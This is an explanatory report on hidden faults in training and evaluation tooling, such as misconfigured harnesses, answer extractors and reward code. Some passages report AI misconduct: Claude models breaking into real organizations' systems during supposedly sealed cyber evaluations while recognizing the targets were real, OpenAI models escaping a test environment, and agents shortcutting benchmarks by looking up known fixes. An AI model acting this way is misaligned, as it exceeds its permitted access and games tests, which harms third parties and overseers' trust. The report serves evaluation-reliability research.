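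If this is right, abstraction could still have contributed. In a large laboratory, each team uses software that other teams wrote, so someone writing a reward function might receive a variable called "response" from shared code without realizing that it contains the reasoning as well as the answer. That would be concealment, even though the person could have checked the shared code. But it is just as possible that the reward function's own code plainly included the reasoning and nobody looked for it, which would be inattention. The error affected only three kinds of task, which suggests a mistake in the code for those tasks rather than in code that every environment used, although the three could have shared a component.

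The Opus 4 case fits neither description. If staff have not agreed that the reward function should ignore the reasoning, they won't see a mistake even when a tool displays everything the function reads.

These companies also employ the people who write their training software, and those people can read all of it, unlike someone who calls `trainer.train()` and cannot easily see what happens next. Anthropic's larger error still affected at least four models. This favours the rival explanation, although it can't show whether the mistake would have been easier to find in a simpler system.

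### Would reading 100 inputs have been enough?

Redwood argues that Anthropic would probably have caught the larger error if somebody had read 100 random examples of the exact text that the reward functions received. The arithmetic supports this. If a share $p$ of episodes is affected, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Error | Share of episodes affected | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
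|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's larger error, in Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| OpenAI's error, in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Anthropic's smaller error, in Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1% |

A sample of 100 inputs would contain about eight examples of Anthropic's larger error. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a reader would need about 200 inputs for OpenAI's error and at least 30,000 for Anthropic's smaller one, which is too many to read by hand. Redwood acknowledges that sampling would probably have missed this smaller error, and suggests concentrating some checks on parts of training with an unusually large influence, such as the end.

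The sample has to consist of what the reward function received. The usual record of an episode contains the model's reasoning whether or not the reward function had access to it, so reading 100 ordinary transcripts would not reveal this fault. The reviewer should also sample episodes rather than environments. Redwood writes of "the 8% of environments that were buggy", but Anthropic's figure is a share of episodes, and a few heavily used environments could account for many of the affected ones. A reviewer who picked environments at random might then find far fewer examples.

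The reader also has to recognize the problem. A careless reader with an independent 50% chance of noticing each example would still catch the larger error about 98% of the time. But someone who does not know that the reasoning should be absent will probably overlook all eight examples for the same reason, and reading more inputs will not help. The data scientist in Kaur's study who accepted the spike at age 38 had a similar difficulty. Redwood's claim applies only if somebody has clearly told the reader to look for exposed reasoning, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication on this point may have continued at Anthropic after Opus 4.

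Timing also limits the method, because a company may not have a representative sample to read before it trains the first model on a new set of environments. Redwood thinks an audit could at least have found the error after the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and perhaps in time to protect Mythos Preview. It estimates that noticing the problem would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training, which could include automated tests of what the reward function reads, would have taken about two weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, made after the error was known, when it was much easier to tell which 100 pieces of text to read.

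## How do misconfigured evaluations go unnoticed?

Developers often discover only when they test the model that a falling loss or a rising reward was misleading. But the test has settings too, and if one is wrong, the evaluation harness usually still finishes and prints a score.

### What a harness sets for its user

A user who names only a model and a benchmark leaves the harness to supply at least eight other things:

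- the wording of the prompt, including any worked examples
- the chat template
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer
- the rule that extracts the answer from the model's reply
- the rule that scores the answer
- the version of the benchmark
- the time limits
- the model's access to the internet

*Introspective Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists many of these settings for its own tests. For multiple-choice questions, the software looks for "ANSWER:" followed by a letter from A to D. For programming questions, it runs the last block of Python code that contains a function and stops it after ten seconds. A right answer in another form, or a correct but slow program, would presumably be marked wrong.

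Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much such settings can change the same model's score. Verma tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

| What changed | Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length, from 8 to 1,024 tokens | GSM8K | 0.08% | 93.2% |
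| Extraction rule, applied to identical answers | GSM8K | 54.6% | 90.4% |
| Order of the same five worked examples | MMLU | 35.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt format and scoring method | MMLU | 21.1% | 77.2% |

Some of these errors are easy to notice. A score of 0.08% is implausible, and 21.1% is below the 25% that guessing would give. Errors that produce a believable score are more dangerous. With a limit of 256 tokens, the default in Hugging Face's GRPO trainer, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on the maths problems. A user might accept that score from a small model, but the model had run out of tokens on 59% of the questions.

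The lowest MMLU score came from a mismatch between two settings that each work on their own. One way to score a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters at a particular position in its reply. Verma combined this method with a chat template that did not reliably put the letter at that position. The gap between scoring methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, so someone who tried the settings on Mistral first would have seen little sign of a problem.

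### A formatting gain that looks like learning

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the extractor misses 15% of the correct answers. The reported score is

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.15) = 0.68$$

If the developer then trains the model and it learns only to write answers in the expected format, the score rises from 68% to 80% with no gain in ability. The format may be useful to someone whose software has to read the answers, but the developer would be wrong to report that the model had become better at maths.

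Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), the book of reinforcement learning failures mentioned earlier, recommends evaluating the original model and the trained one in exactly the same way. That prevents many false comparisons, but not this one, because the same extractor penalizes only the model that has not learned the format.

Reading the rejected answers works better. Of every 100 answers in the example, the harness marks 32 as wrong, but 12 of those are correct. A developer who reads ten rejected answers at random has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one correct answer that the extractor missed.

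Extraction errors of this size do occur. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes an evaluation toolkit, tested three models on labeling 100 sentences as positive or negative. Llama-2-13b scored lowest, at 58%, when the scoring software was set up for replies containing little besides the label. When the software instead searched the same replies for the label, the score rose to 91% and the model became competitive with the others. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction filter, and a model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Singh was studying whether compression damages models, and no effect of compression in that study was as large as the effect of changing the filter.

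An extractor can also be too loose. In Verma's comparison, the rule that scored 54.6% accepted several phrases and patterns as signs of a final answer and sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. The two stricter rules scored 87.9% and 90.4%. A user would have little reason to question either of the higher scores, yet the 2.5-point gap between them is as large as many of the differences people use to rank models.

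### How small tests hide errors

A score also varies with the questions that happen to be in the test. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 points with 500. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points in each direction with 36 questions and 4 points with 500.

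This variation lets people attribute a wrong score to chance. Suppose the developer in the example expects 80% and sees 68%. With 36 questions, the shortfall is 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be bad luck. With 500 questions, it is 6.7 standard errors, which is too large to reasonably attribute to luck.

Verma used about 36 questions from each dataset to choose between saved versions of a search agent. One version scored 66.7% on trivia questions and 41.7% on questions people had typed into a search engine. On 500 questions from each dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and versions of similar ability changed places in the ranking. Some decline was likely, because a score chosen for being high has probably benefited from luck. The same training method looked best on both the smaller and larger tests.

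Testing on more questions reduces the effect of luck but does not correct a wrong setting. Verma has two sets of results for that training method, both with 500 questions per dataset, with overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Verma suspects a difference in the data, the extraction code, the description of the search tool or some other part of the set-up, but has not found out which.

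An evaluation setting can even reverse a conclusion. In another of Verma's experiments, training appeared to raise a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 26.7%, a gain of only five questions out of 30. When Verma let both versions reason at length before answering, which is how people normally use such a model, the original scored 45.8% and the trained version scored 22.2%.

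An overall score can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems. Their average scores differed by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. A misconfiguration could likewise leave the overall score almost unchanged if it made some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

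### Published scores that moved

In 2023, Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA-65B a score of about 49% on MMLU, although Meta had published about 63%. Hugging Face found that people were using three different programs to ask and score the same questions. The original program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. The version of lm-evaluation-harness behind the leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer, which gave LLaMA a much lower score. The harness's developers changed the method, and Hugging Face ran the models again.

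In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that run trained models, with Hugging Face's library, keeping the model, prompts and hardware the same. A small reasoning model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the library and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular engine. Some differences came from the engines' default settings, which users can correct, and others from small numerical differences that optimizations introduce.

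That was the largest gap in the main experiment. Across its 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the typical gap between the best and worst result was about three points, and changing the engine rarely changed the ranking of the models. But three points can matter when two models have similar scores, and readers often can't tell which engine produced a score. Among papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the engine, according to Verma's summary of the same study.

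Tests of agents have more settings that can go wrong. One is the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 using the team's own scaffold. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The team also corrected a few grading errors, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now lists the benchmark as solved.

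In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of agents' attempts at a benchmark's 45 hardest tasks. They found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could complete by a shortcut. They argue that these faults were hard to find earlier because weaker agents failed before reaching them. A wrong reference answer doesn't affect any score if no agent gets far enough to give the right one.

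Nadgir and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested several scaffolds. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold but 51.3% with the leaderboard's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with the leaderboard's scaffold and 92.3% with Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. A user who tried only Opus 4.6 would have concluded that the leaderboard's scaffold worked well.

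An evaluation can also let agents find the answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents repair faults in real programs whose correct repairs are already public. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, reports that agents could find the repair in the program's stored history or look it up online. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, blocked both methods and reran a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. This changed the score by less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 9.1 points for the later Opus 4.8 Max. An unchanged setting that barely affects one model's score can therefore seriously distort a later model's score.

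### An open connection in a sealed test

The most serious recent case also involved network access. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which the model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such exercises in an environment run by a partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

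Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection. Anthropic's staff could read the prompt, but it described only the intended setting, and the actual setting was in an environment that another company had built. A problem can be hidden in this way whenever one team relies on another's software.

Inattention also contributed, because Anthropic had records that showed the problem but nobody acted on them at the time. In one exercise, Claude attacked a real target in four runs, and in all four it recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents among 141,006 runs. The two affected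 organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The same partner had built all four exercises, and at least one had been misconfigured about six months before anyone noticed.

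Reading a random sample of transcripts would have been a poor way to find these incidents. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search involved a break-in, so a sample of 100 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one. More runs may have had an open connection without an attack, but a reader might not have noticed it. Testing internet access directly is much more reliable. Anthropic says one measure that could have prevented the incidents was carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations. A simple version of that check would be to try opening a public website from the test machine.

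The misconfiguration only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although it still believed that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. In a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

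### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj uses "evaluation blindness" for cases where a system is failing but its measurements look the same as those of a working system, and no other signal in use reveals the failure. Bajaj separates structural blindness, where no available signal could expose the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has set it up.

The blindness was incidental in nearly all the cases above. The harness had saved the rejected answers, the engine had recorded which answers reached the length limit, and someone could have tested the connection. Bajaj classes the bug in TRL's corrected KL penalty as structural, but an audit of the token ratios would have exposed it, so it was incidental too. Contaminated benchmarks come closer to structural blindness. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) could check the StarCoder models' training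 data for test questions because that data is public, but users of most commercial models cannot make the same check.

Bajaj also reports that 53% of 36 public incidents involving deployed systems were silent. That figure is a weak guide to how common silent failures are, since it depends on which incidents became public and which of those Bajaj selected. Bajaj's category of evaluation failures is "100% blind by definition", so its rate is an assumption.

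Having software read the transcripts can reduce incidental blindness. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that look for four problems: broken tools, unclear answer formats, access to the answers, and tasks that a model can pass by guessing. The scanners found confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. The scanners also missed faults, and their accuracy varied widely between benchmarks.

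Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts someone needs to check, without finding a fault, to rule out one that affects at least 5% of all transcripts. A person who recognizes 80% of the affected transcripts needs to check about 75, and a scanner that recognizes half needs to check about 120. Checking that many is manageable for an ordinary configuration error, but ruling out anything as rare as the break-ins would take far more.

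Another check is to test a model whose score is already known. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reports that its developers rewrote their evaluation software and compared 18 of the new version's scores with published scores for the same models. The median difference was about two points, which suggests that the software mostly worked. But two programming scores differed by about 13 points, which the developers attribute to different choices about how to generate or process the answers. Without this comparison, a user would have seen that one model scored 44.5% on a programming test, but not that the model's creators had reported 57.9%.

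### What a shared harness changes

A shared harness prevents laboratories from choosing a more generous extractor for their own models, but the same settings can still favor some models over others. The scoring mismatch that Verma studied hurt Qwen far more than Mistral, so a leaderboard with that fault would have compared the two unfairly.

A shared harness also gives more people a chance to notice an error, and one repair can correct many scores, as happened with MMLU. Such repairs are now routine for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. Its 4.0 release fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Users can now see from the version number whether they need to rerun a model, need only regrade its old answers, or can keep its old scores.

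Shared software also makes automatic checks easier to reuse. Mohl and colleagues chose only benchmarks that run in Inspect, a common evaluation framework, partly so that their scanners could read all the transcripts.

CAIS contributed its SWE-Bench Pro fixes to Harbor, the shared framework it had used, but warned that the official copies of the test environments might remain unpatched. Someone could therefore run the same benchmark in Harbor and still give the agent access to the answers.

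Some laboratories write their own evaluation software. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), LFM2's developers used an internal harness because open-source ones may miss correct answers in an unexpected format. Verma's results suggest this concern is reasonable. But outsiders can't run a private harness, so they can't tell whether it has corrected that error or introduced another.

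## Is abstraction the cause, or does it prevent more errors than it hides?

A laboratory that writes its own evaluation software avoids the errors in public software but may introduce others. The same is true of training software. Many of the faults described so far were in shared tools, but those tools may still have done more good than harm, because their users might have made more mistakes without them.

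### Gradients that nobody has to derive

Automatic differentiation is the clearest example of an abstraction that prevents errors. Programmers used to work out a network's gradients on paper and write code for each formula. PyTorch instead records the operations in the forward pass and applies the chain rule to them.

A tiny network shows how the manual method can go wrong. Its output is $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, and its loss is the squared difference between that output and a target $y$. If $w_1 x$ is negative, the output is zero and a small change in $w_1$ has no effect, so the gradient for $w_1$ is zero. A programmer who overlooks this will use the formula for the positive case everywhere:

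$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 2\,\bigl(w_2 \max(0, w_1 x) - y\bigr)\,w_2\,x$$

With $x = 1$, $y = 3$, $w_1 = -0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, the formula gives −12 instead of 0. The program raises no error, and the loss may well fall anyway because the formula is right whenever $w_1 x$ is positive.

Automatic differentiation rules out this kind of silent failure. It also reduces the amount of testing needed, because PyTorch's developers can check each operation's gradient once, whereas people who derive gradients by hand need to check them for every new network. Nobody appears to have counted the mistakes that hand derivation produced, but there were probably many.

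The protection covers only the calculus. In the faulty KL penalties, the software correctly differentiated the wrong formula.

### Attention for other problems

Nobody can check every layer of a training program, from the data down to the processor's instructions. If users can rely on PyTorch's gradients, they can spend the time on something else, and their data would be a good choice. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) sorted 375 reports of faults, which came from online posts, public code and interviews with 20 developers. These were some of the most common:

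| Fault | Reports in posts and code | Reports in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Wrong array shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong use of a library's interface | 10 | 0 |

The researchers then surveyed 21 other developers. Almost all (95%) had encountered problems with training data, and 78% of those said the problems took a lot of effort to identify and fix. About two thirds had encountered wrong array shapes, but none of them said these took a lot of effort.

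Neither an explicit training loop nor the Trainer would fix wrong labels or a shortage of data, so for these faults the choice between them matters only if one leaves people more time to look at the data. The taxonomy can't show whether one does, because it does not include how high-level each developer's tools were. It also excludes tutorials and toy programs, where beginners make many of their mistakes.

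People may also not use the time they save to check anything. Participants in the gauge experiments had other work to do and stopped checking the automation, but there is no evidence that this improved their other work.

*AlignTune* (2026) describes a toolkit that adds another layer on top of TRL for similar reasons. The paper notes that people who use TRL directly have to write their own reward and evaluation code. They also have to manage the order in which their program loads its libraries, or Unsloth can interfere with TRL. A researcher who got the order wrong might compare Unsloth with what they mistakenly believed was plain TRL. The toolkit keeps the two separate automatically, which could prevent such mistakes, though the paper does not measure how many.

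### Using a network without knowing how it works

A more ambitious argument is that neural networks are themselves an abstraction that hardly leaks. To adapt an older method such as a support vector machine, people often have to learn its mathematics. But a programmer with basic algebra can learn Keras in a few days, then change a network's size, activation function or the connections between its layers, and the network will usually still train. The programmer needs a rough idea of what the loss and the optimizer do, but doesn't need to know how automatic differentiation works.

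Some people who have tried less standard combinations reply that a new loss function often fails with an existing network, and that they could not get the two to work together without understanding what was happening inside.

A network that trains despite almost any change will also train despite mistakes. One developer interviewed for the taxonomy loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and recalled that "it was running and I actually don't understand how it even ran". People can therefore get a network to train without knowing its internals, as the argument claims, but successful training is poor evidence that the network has learned what they intended.

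### Many users and one repair

Shared code also has more people to notice its faults. Suppose each user has one chance in a thousand of noticing a particular fault. The chance that at least one of $n$ users notices it is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

which is 63% for 1,000 users and more than 99% for 5,000. Someone with the same fault in private code would still have one chance in a thousand. Once a user reports the fault, a single repair can also help everyone, as happened with the MMLU scores.

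This calculation assumes that users notice faults independently, but most of them watch the same few plots. If a fault leaves those plots looking normal, thousands of extra users may not make it much more likely to be noticed. The gradient accumulation bug remained in some of the most popular tools for three years after it was first reported.

Automated tests can miss library bugs. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined 313 bug fixes and more than 7,700 test functions in two libraries for language models. Most of the bugs went undetected because the tests did not exercise the faulty code properly or did not check for the right result. Private training code may well have even fewer tests, but the study did not make that comparison.

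Repairs don't reach everyone quickly either. Wen and colleagues note that a training framework often requires specific versions of the libraries it depends on, so it can keep using a faulty version after the library's developers have corrected it. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) report that the gradient accumulation bug has repeatedly come back after developers fixed it. They also describe an old TRL bug that stopped models from learning to end their replies if users followed TRL's own examples. TRL's developers fixed it, but Amazon later found a similar fault in another framework's code for GLM-5.3-Flash.

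### The libraries with the most bugs

Matrenok and colleagues had worked with many training libraries and observed that the ones that tried to serve the most users and purposes had the most bugs. They blamed the frequent addition of new features.

This is an impression rather than a count, and popular libraries would have more known bugs even if their code were no worse, because more people report them. But the explanation is plausible. The bug in TRL's corrected KL penalty appeared only when a user combined three particular settings. A tool with 100 settings has 161,700 possible sets of three. Most of these do not interact, but no team could test them all. A programmer's own training loop has to work only with the settings its author uses.

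The cause in that case is the library's generality more than its hidden code, since a library that showed all its code would have just as many combinations to test. Matrenok and colleagues still built their own training software on TRL, so they presumably thought that was better than starting from scratch.

### Counting faults by location

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and the training framework each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, the compiler for 8%, and other sources for 4%. About two thirds of the errors therefore came from outside the user's code.

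Seventy of the 88 cases came from GitHub issues, where people mostly report faults in libraries. Someone who finds a mistake in their own training loop usually corrects it without reporting it, so these cases don't show that shared code is more dangerous. To compare error rates, researchers would also need to know how many training runs used each kind of code.

One of the 88 errors affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 processors for three and a half months. Some layers had identical copies on several processors. A bug in DeepSpeed, a library for large training jobs, limited the size of the gradients for these layers on only one processor, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating another one. In a small reproduction, merging the mismatched copies raised the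 test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

An explicit loop like the one in Hugging Face's course could not have trained BLOOM. A team that avoided DeepSpeed would have needed another library or its own code to keep the copies equal, and either could have had a similar bug.

### Five versions of one algorithm

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing abstraction levels in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They trained five libraries' versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same settings, running each version five times on each of 56 Atari games.

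Half the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines produced a player that beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of runs with RLlib and Tianshou. The level of abstraction does not explain the gap. CleanRL puts the whole algorithm in a single readable file, while Stable Baselines3 lets users train with one call, yet the two did about equally well overall.

Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example, which a user might copy at any level of abstraction. RLlib's results remain unexplained. Hundal and colleagues concede that they may have configured it wrongly, although they followed its examples closely and later rechecked the code.

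The three stronger libraries still differed significantly in nine games. Three of these differences arose because a default setting in the software that runs the games let Baselines play longer before the game restarted. In Atlantis, this raised Baselines' average score from about 848,000 to 2,088,000. Someone who used only Baselines would have had no reason to think the score was wrong.

The study is good evidence that several levels of abstraction contain hidden differences. It is weaker evidence about users' mistakes, because the same careful researchers set up all five libraries. It also shows an advantage of having more than one implementation, since nobody could have found the differences by comparing results if everyone had used the same library.

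### Would lower-level code have prevented the faults?

Another approach is to ask whether each fault would have happened if the user had written that part of the program with less help. The answers in the last column are judgements, and the cases are not a random sample, since they include only faults that somebody found.

| Fault | Where it lay | Who could have seen it | What exposed it | Would lower-level code have prevented it? |
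|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients not reset | User's own loop | The programmer | Usually poor results | No, but the Trainer would |
| Features selected before the split | User's own program | The programmer | Splitting the data first | No, but a pipeline can |
| Average of unequal batches | Trainer, other tools and users' loops | Anyone who read the code | A run without accumulation | No |
| Gradients limited on one processor | DeepSpeed | Anyone who read its source code | Work on another problem | Unlikely |
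| Transposed weights | Conversion code | Anyone who knew the normal starting loss | Reading the code | Unlikely |
| Stop token left out | Framework's loss mask | Anyone who printed the mask | Comparison with the official format | Possibly |
| Updates lost to rounding | 16-bit weights | Anyone who compared weights before and after a step | A reference check | No |
| Flipped reward | Researchers' own code | Anyone who read the answers | The finished model's answers | No |
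| KL penalty with the wrong gradient | Published pseudocode and libraries | Anyone who could derive the gradient | A derivation | No |
| Wrong ratio in the KL correction | TRL | Anyone who read its source code | Comparison with the published formula | Possibly |
| Two sets of probabilities | Between vLLM and the training program | Anyone who logged both | Comparing them | Yes, but training would be slower |
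| Wrong output from a compiled model | PyTorch's compiler | Anyone who turned it off | Comparing the outputs | Yes, but training would be slower |
| Reasoning exposed to grading | Laboratories' reward code | Staff who read its inputs | A scan at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Correct answers marked wrong | Extraction rule | Anyone who read the rejected answers | Scoring the same answers again | No |
| Open connection in a sealed test | A partner's software | Anyone who tested the connection | A search of old records | Unclear |

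Lower-level code would clearly have prevented only two of the 15 faults, and in both cases the user had turned on a second program to save time. It would not have helped with seven others, two of which a higher-level tool could have prevented. The table therefore gives little reason to think abstraction caused most of these failures.

The evidence gives more reason to think that abstraction made some of the failures harder to notice. A user would have had to read other people's source code to find the DeepSpeed bug or the wrong ratio in TRL directly. But anyone could have found many of the other faults by printing a value, reading some answers or repeating a run.

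### Three separate claims

People who blame abstraction for training failures may mean that it creates faults, hides them, or leaves people unable to recognize them, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Abstraction creates some faults because it adds interfaces that people can misuse. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that many bugs in these frameworks come from misusing an interface or from a wrong configuration, and that many appear only with particular versions of PyTorch or of the software that runs the graphics processors. Abstraction also prevents faults, such as wrong gradients and forgotten resets. No study has measured both effects in comparable groups of users, so the claim that abstraction creates more faults than it prevents has no good support.

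The best supported of the three claims is that abstraction hides faults, at least in the sense that it removes information people need. Nearly half the problems in Amazon's tests were in software beneath the framework, and Wen and colleagues cite a study in which half of such dependency bugs appeared in a different component from the one that caused them. Tambon and colleagues suggest that users who get a strange result without an error message may look for the mistake in their own code and never suspect the library. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor also found many more flaws when it could read the code and logs.

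It is much less certain that people would catch many more faults if tools hid less. The leaks in public notebooks were visible, and the maintainers of TRL and PyTorch could read the code that contained their bugs. Gwardys found that most real silent bugs lie in the code around the model, and an explicit loop shows only part of that code.

The evidence that abstraction leaves people unable to recognize faults is the most indirect. Recognition clearly takes knowledge. Verma describes a TRL setting that averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long answers more influence than short ones. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and another has 300 tokens and an advantage of −1. On fresh answers without a KL penalty, each token's loss is minus its answer's advantage. If the software averages within each answer first, the overall loss is zero. If it averages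 over all the tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{100 \times (-1) + 300 \times 1}{400} = 0.5$$

A user who knows to expect a loss of zero can tell from this number that the longer answer counts for more, which may or may not be what they want, but a user who doesn't know that sees an ordinary loss. The forum user made the opposite mistake by worrying about a GRPO loss of zero, which was normal.

A developer in Tambon and colleagues' survey similarly wrote that wrong parameter settings are "quite hard to debug without DL [deep learning] knowledge". But none of this shows that high-level tools caused the lack of knowledge, since beginners may simply prefer such tools. Shen and Tamkin's trial found that people learned less when an AI assistant could write their code, but a training library is a different kind of help. No published study appears to have followed people who learned on different tools.

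## Which tool designs keep important details visible?

A tool can run the training loop for the user without hiding it. It can show more of what the loop does, check the run automatically, or require the user to make an important decision before training starts. These approaches should help with different problems.

| Approach | If the tool conceals a detail | If the user does not look | If the user would not understand |
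|---|---|---|---|
| Show more | Helps | Little help | Little help |
| Check automatically | Helps if a check covers the fault | Helps if somebody reads the alarm | Helps if the alarm explains the fault |
| Refuse to run | Helps if the developers foresaw the fault | Helps, because the work stops | Helps if the error message explains the choice |

These entries are predictions based on how each approach works. Researchers have measured automatic checks far more than the other two approaches, and they have mostly counted the faults that software flags. That count may differ from the number of faults people notice as a result.

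### Code that people can read

CleanRL puts a whole reinforcement learning algorithm in one file, so a reader can follow the calculation from the rewards to the update without opening another. Its results on Atari games suggest that code can be readable without performing worse, but nobody tested whether its readers catch more faults.

Hugging Face has a similar policy for models. Its Transformers library keeps the code for each model's forward pass in one file, even when much of it repeats another model's, but when repeated code contains a bug, someone has to fix every copy. Hugging Face marks copied passages with a comment, and an automatic test fails if a marked copy no longer matches the original. More recently, it has let contributors write only the parts of a model that differ from an existing one, and a program generates the full file for people to read.

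One of the silent errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced involved dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and should stop during evaluation. In the Transformers library, the versions of models that used a fast attention routine left dropout on during evaluation, so their results varied from run to run. If those models had shared one function, a single fix would have been enough, but someone reading a model's own file would have been less likely to see the fault.

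Other libraries leave the training loop in the user's program and take over only the parts that are hard to write. Hugging Face's Accelerate does this for training on several processors. Jiang and colleagues describe a user who adapted a working program this way and found that the model stopped learning. The program created the optimizer before wrapping the model for distributed training. The wrapper replaced the model's parameters with new, flattened ones, so the optimizer still held the old parameters, which the model no longer used.

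Both steps were visible in the user's own program, but the loop did not show that wrapping a model replaces its parameters. The user had found a setting that fixed the problem without learning why it worked. An explicit loop shows which operations happen and in what order, but those operations can still hide details the user needs to know.

### Settings and examples on the screen

A tool can also print the final values it will use, once it has combined the user's choices with the defaults and its own calculations. Printing the calculated values is useful because users never type them. In one error Jiang and colleagues studied, Transformers miscalculated the number of training steps under gradient accumulation, and training stopped early. With 9,600 examples, a batch size of 8 and four batches per update, for example, each pass through the data takes 300 updates, so three passes should take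 900. If the tool prints 600, the user can see the mistake before training starts. Jiang and colleagues' automatic checker missed the Transformers error because it does not track ordinary numbers.

Printing all the Trainer's settings would produce more than 100 lines, and few people would read them more than once. A shorter list could contain only the values the tool calculated and those that changed since the user's last run.

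The most useful display of training data is probably a single example in its final form, with the tokens that count towards the loss highlighted. This would reveal faults such as the missing stop token in GLM-5.3-Flash's loss mask. In reinforcement learning, the display would also show the exact text that the reward function receives, so a user who knew that the chain of thought should be left out could see that it had been included.

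Displaying simple facts about a batch, such as its size and the dimensions of its images, would expose other faults. One program that Jiang and colleagues examined enlarged images to 1,024 pixels on each side instead of 224. The loss and accuracy kept changing during training, so the mistake wasn't apparent from either. In another case, the software that prepared inputs for Pixtral, a model that reads images and text, returned only the first item of each batch. A user who asked for batches of eight would have been training on one example at a time. Printing the batch size before and after processing would reveal this even to someone who knew nothing about Pixtral, because the two numbers should match. The image size is harder to check because the user has to know that 224 is right.

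Such displays help only when they are turned on. The swift documentation clearly explains the mismatch that can arise between the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them, and it lists 16 measurements of the problem. But swift logs none of them unless the user sets an option or turns on a correction, both of which are off by default, so users have to know about the mismatch before they can see it. TRL logs the size of the mismatch by default.

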